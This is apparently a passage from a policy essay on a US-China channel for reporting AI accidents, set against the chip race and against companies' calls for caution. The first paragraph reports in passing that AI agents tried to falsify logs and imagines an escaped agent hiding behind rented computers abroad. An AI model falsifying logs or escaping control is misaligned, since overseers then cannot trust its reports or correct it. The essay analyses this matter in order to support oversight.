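Like the 1963 hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, the AI channel limits neither side's capabilities and relies on the state that had the accident to report it. But the superpowers owned their nuclear weapons and could order their armed forces to account for them. An AI accident would probably begin inside a private company, which might not notice it and might fear that reporting it would bring lawsuits or drive away customers. The agents at Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, so even an honest company might give its government a wrong account. Radar can detect a missile, but an escaped agent could work through rented computers in a third country and look like an ordinary criminal. The superpowers also published the terms of both agreements, which the United States and China had apparently not done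 for the AI channel by early December.

### Competing while they talk

The agreement to report accidents did not commit either government to reducing their number. Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China. At the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. VOA also quotes him calling AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and saying that "we have to be careful". He evidently accepts that AI poses some danger, but not that other governments should help set limits on American companies.

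Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new controls to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met, and that China threatened countermeasures. But Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits, and said "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". He also suggested Nvidia might be able to sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

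Bessent used the danger from AI to justify both the dialogue and the race. According to a Reuters report carried by 聯合新聞網 in *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which had reportedly been used in cyberattacks. Amodei's case for keeping a lead is similar, though Bessent was talking mainly about attacks, not accidents. A Chinese official could make the same argument about American AI agents, which had broken into more systems that year than Chinese agents were publicly known to have.

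China is trying to depend less on American technology. Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence, but Bessent said they had ordered few because China was building its own. He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. In early December, an official at China's industry ministry promised continued support for breakthroughs in advanced chips and algorithms and said the government would use an AI fund to encourage investment. According to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, the official put the Chinese AI industry at more than 6,600 companies and 1.2 trillion yuan (about $180 billion). Much of that activity involves factories, robots and phones, so the total is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. The support for chips is better evidence, because advanced models need them.

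Chinese officials tend to speak of development and self-reliance, whereas Trump speaks of winning. On 1 December China's commerce ministry accused Washington of using its rules on overseas computing power to suppress Chinese AI, and objected to sanctions on Chinese start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. The ministry described China's own new regulations as "defensive in nature", according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Each government presented its own measures as protection and its rival's as aggression, much as the spiral model predicts.

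### The companies' appeals to slow down

The heads of two leading American companies asked for more caution at least twice that autumn. After Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could also help the incident channel, since they might notice an accident that managers had missed or preferred not to report. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than themselves. Amodei and Altman both published further appeals for caution on 30 November.

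Neither government agreed to slow down. Trump had already called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and in Shenzhen he said Washington would not allow rules that destroyed the technology's potential. Some members of Congress disagreed, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who responded to Wang's essay by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

The fullest Chinese reply came from government advisers and academics at a forum in Hong Kong in early December. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, put development above everything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, said evidence and market conditions, not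 appeals from powerful people with interests at stake, should set the pace of progress. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said AI systems had already begun helping to improve themselves, but he preferred continuous monitoring to a slowdown.

These experts disagreed with Amodei more about the remedy than about the danger. The systems Gao would restrict might well include the ones Amodei wants to develop more slowly. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, which has safety standards and compulsory incident reports but still innovates. Aviation regulators do ground particular aircraft, though, and China was among the first countries to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash, in 2019. A similar rule for AI could require a company to suspend a model after an unexplained incident without slowing the whole industry. Both governments might find that easier to accept than a general slowdown, but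 the company's competitors would keep working while its model was suspended.

### A first step, or the limit?

Experts who welcome the dialogue do not expect much from it soon. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for others. Brookings had already called the May decision to hold talks a significant outcome that had received too little attention.

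Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder for both. He still thinks the talks could help the two governments understand the risks. He and the more hopeful experts largely agree on the value of the channel but disagree about whether anything larger could follow.

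The United States could take a larger step by easing its export controls on chips in return for stronger Chinese safety precautions. The Carnegie Endowment says that Washington should reject any such deal, and that a grand bargain to end the competition is neither realistic nor desirable. It does see more to talk about than in 2024, because China has begun to invest more in AI safety. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such talks would not require either side to give up chips or admit to an accident, and Bessent had already said he expected to exchange methods of pre-release testing. A detailed exchange about tests could still help a rival improve its systems, a risk that Bucknall and colleagues identified.

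Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and Washington complains that China has not supplied rare earths (metals used in electronics) as promised, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The AI dialogue is still part of the trade negotiations, so a dispute over rare earths could interrupt it. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, separated their hotline from disarmament.
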